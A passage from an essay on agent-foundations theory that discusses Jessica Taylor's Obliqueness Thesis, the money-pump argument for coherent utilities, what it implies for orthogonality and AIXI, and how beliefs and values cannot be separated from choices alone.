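Jessica Taylor, who worked with Leike on reflective oracles, raises a different problem in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She argues that we can't assume unintelligent agents have coherent probabilities and a utility function from the start. These arise in the limit of high intelligence, arguably because an incoherent agent can lose money without getting anything in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. Someone can offer it three swaps that leave it with what it started with, minus three cents.

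If Taylor is right, values tend to change in form as intelligence grows. She takes this to contradict a strong version of orthogonality and perhaps a weak one as well. AIXI can't show this effect, because its definition assumes a utility function from the start. For the same reason, our ability to give AIXI a different utility function doesn't show that a less coherent agent would keep its values as it became more intelligent. However, Taylor's argument doesn't settle what the eventual utility function is about, since a coherent agent can maximise a bounded number of paperclips as easily as a bounded number of people helped.

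Taylor's argument covers beliefs as well as values, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In Mennen's formula for goals about the world, the agent multiplies each program's weight by the utility it assigns to what happens in that program. If we halve a program's weight and double its utilities, the product and all the agent's choices stay the same. We can therefore describe the same agent as thinking the program likely and caring little about it, or as thinking it unlikely and caring a lot. To change the goal while keeping the same beliefs, we must first decide which part of the product counts as belief. In AIXI, the universal mixture is the belief part by definition, but we couldn't work that out from the agent's choices alone.
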